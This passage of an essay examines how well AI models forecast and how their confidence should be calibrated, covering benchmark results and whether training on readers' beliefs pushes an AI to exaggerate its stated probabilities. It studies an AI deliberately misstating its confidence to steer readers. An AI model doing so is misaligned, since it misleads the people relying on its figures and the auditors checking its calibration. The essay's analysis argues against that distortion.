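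A second comparison comes from ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that the two would draw level in late 2026. By July 2026, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the difference between superforecasters and several AI systems was no longer statistically significant.

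*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, the company that organises superforecasters' work, objects that the human figures date from a single exercise in 2024. That is fair, and the institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026. But the objection doesn't apply to live contests. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August. De Neufville works with one of the competing companies, though the leaderboard is public.

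Ordinary use of a language model may give weaker forecasts. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, Li, Li and Cong (2026) gave six Claude and Qwen models just the text of 3,000 resolved questions. On events after the models' training data ended, the four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192. These scores were only 0.024 to 0.033 better than always answering with the base rate, and newer or larger versions were not significantly better.

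The best AI forecasters are thus about as accurate as teams of professionals, and few paid raters forecast that well. A rater who prefers whichever forecast is closer to their own belief will often pull such a system towards a worse estimate. This is an inference, since the tournaments tested forecasting rather than grading.

### Claims that no outcome will settle

Many hedged claims can't be scored during training. A forecast about traffic in 2040 will resolve too late to train today's AI. "The tram line would probably have cut congestion" can't be checked if the council rejects the line. "The mayor's case is probably weak" has no agreed test. A developer that scored only checkable forecasts might find its AI well calibrated on those and just as overconfident as before on other claims. The transfer results of Bani-Harouni and Damani give some hope that calibration carries over, but both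 found that it does so unevenly.

A proper score also doesn't measure whether an answer is clear, relevant or well explained. An AI that replied only "70%" could score as well as one that explained the same forecast. Raters are still the natural judges of these qualities, and the developer could hide the probability while they grade the rest of the answer. The developer could then also use resolved questions to check which raters prefer the more accurate forecasts.

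### Calibrating the text or the reader

A perfectly calibrated forecast can still leave a reader with the wrong belief. Suppose the AI correctly gives the tram line a 90% chance, and a reader who starts at 50% gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight. The odds of 9 to 1 shrink to 3 to 1, and the reader ends at 75%. To bring this reader to 90%, the AI would have to claim odds of 81 to 1, or 98.8%.

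Vodrahalli and colleagues tested this kind of exaggeration in 2022. They used thousands of earlier interactions to model how people combine an AI's advice with their own opinion, then altered the AI's stated confidence to improve the person's final answer. Across four tasks involving images, text and tables of data, people did better when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been.

In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues trained an AI by scoring the beliefs its answers produced in a reader. The AI wrote long answers that included statements of confidence, and a second AI, playing the reader, used them to assign probabilities on a related question. The first AI's reward was the log score of those probabilities. Its text led to better-calibrated forecasts than text from models trained for factual accuracy, with similar accuracy, and the improvement held with human readers.

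Suppose a proper score is applied to the reader's belief, and a reader who sees p ends up believing g(p). The AI's expected score is then highest when g(p) = q, where q is the AI's own probability. Reporting q is best only if the reader takes it at face value. If the reader under-reacts, the reward that encourages honesty in *Rewarding Doubt* would lead the AI to exaggerate.

Later methods mostly adjust how confident a text sounds. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) estimate the range of probabilities that readers would take from a sentence and adjust its average to match how often such answers are right. They then rewrite the sentence with hedges that convey the new range. This improved calibration by up to 58%, but AI models stood in for the readers. The method also corrects what people think a sentence claims, not what they believe after weighing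 it against their own opinion.

The case for compensating is that forecasts exist to inform decisions, and a true number that leaves people at 75% has informed them badly. Exaggeration can even help when only some readers need it. Suppose half of them under-react as above and half take the AI at its word. The table shows how far their beliefs fall short of the ideal on average, measured by the extra expected penalty under each score:

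| The AI states | Readers' beliefs | Average extra Brier penalty | Average extra log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75% and 90% | 0.011 | 0.036 |
| 98.8% | 90% and 98.8% | 0.004 | 0.063 |

Exaggeration does better than honesty under the Brier score but worse under the log score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. The choice between the scores depends on how much harm a trusting reader would suffer in the one case in ten where the council says no.

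Real readers also vary more than this. The card players in Augenblick and colleagues' study over-reacted to weak evidence, so exaggerating a forecast of 55% would increase their error. The face experiment suggests that the right distortion would also depend on each reader's starting belief, which is seldom available to the AI.

An exaggeration tuned to raters would also go out of date. In the hospital records studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, radiologists rejected far fewer of the AI's flags by the second year, so an exaggeration tuned to the first year would have overshot. Readers who kept track would notice that events called 98.8% likely happened only 90% of the time, and would trust the next forecast less. Anyone auditing the AI would find it miscalibrated, and the error would carry over into any other program that used its figures.

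These objections apply to changing the stated probability, but a developer can help readers without changing it. The AI can state 90%, give the base rate, explain which evidence is new, and mention how often its 90% forecasts have come true. Training could reward the AI for stating probabilities that match outcomes, and use what readers believe afterward only to choose among explanations that leave the probability unchanged.
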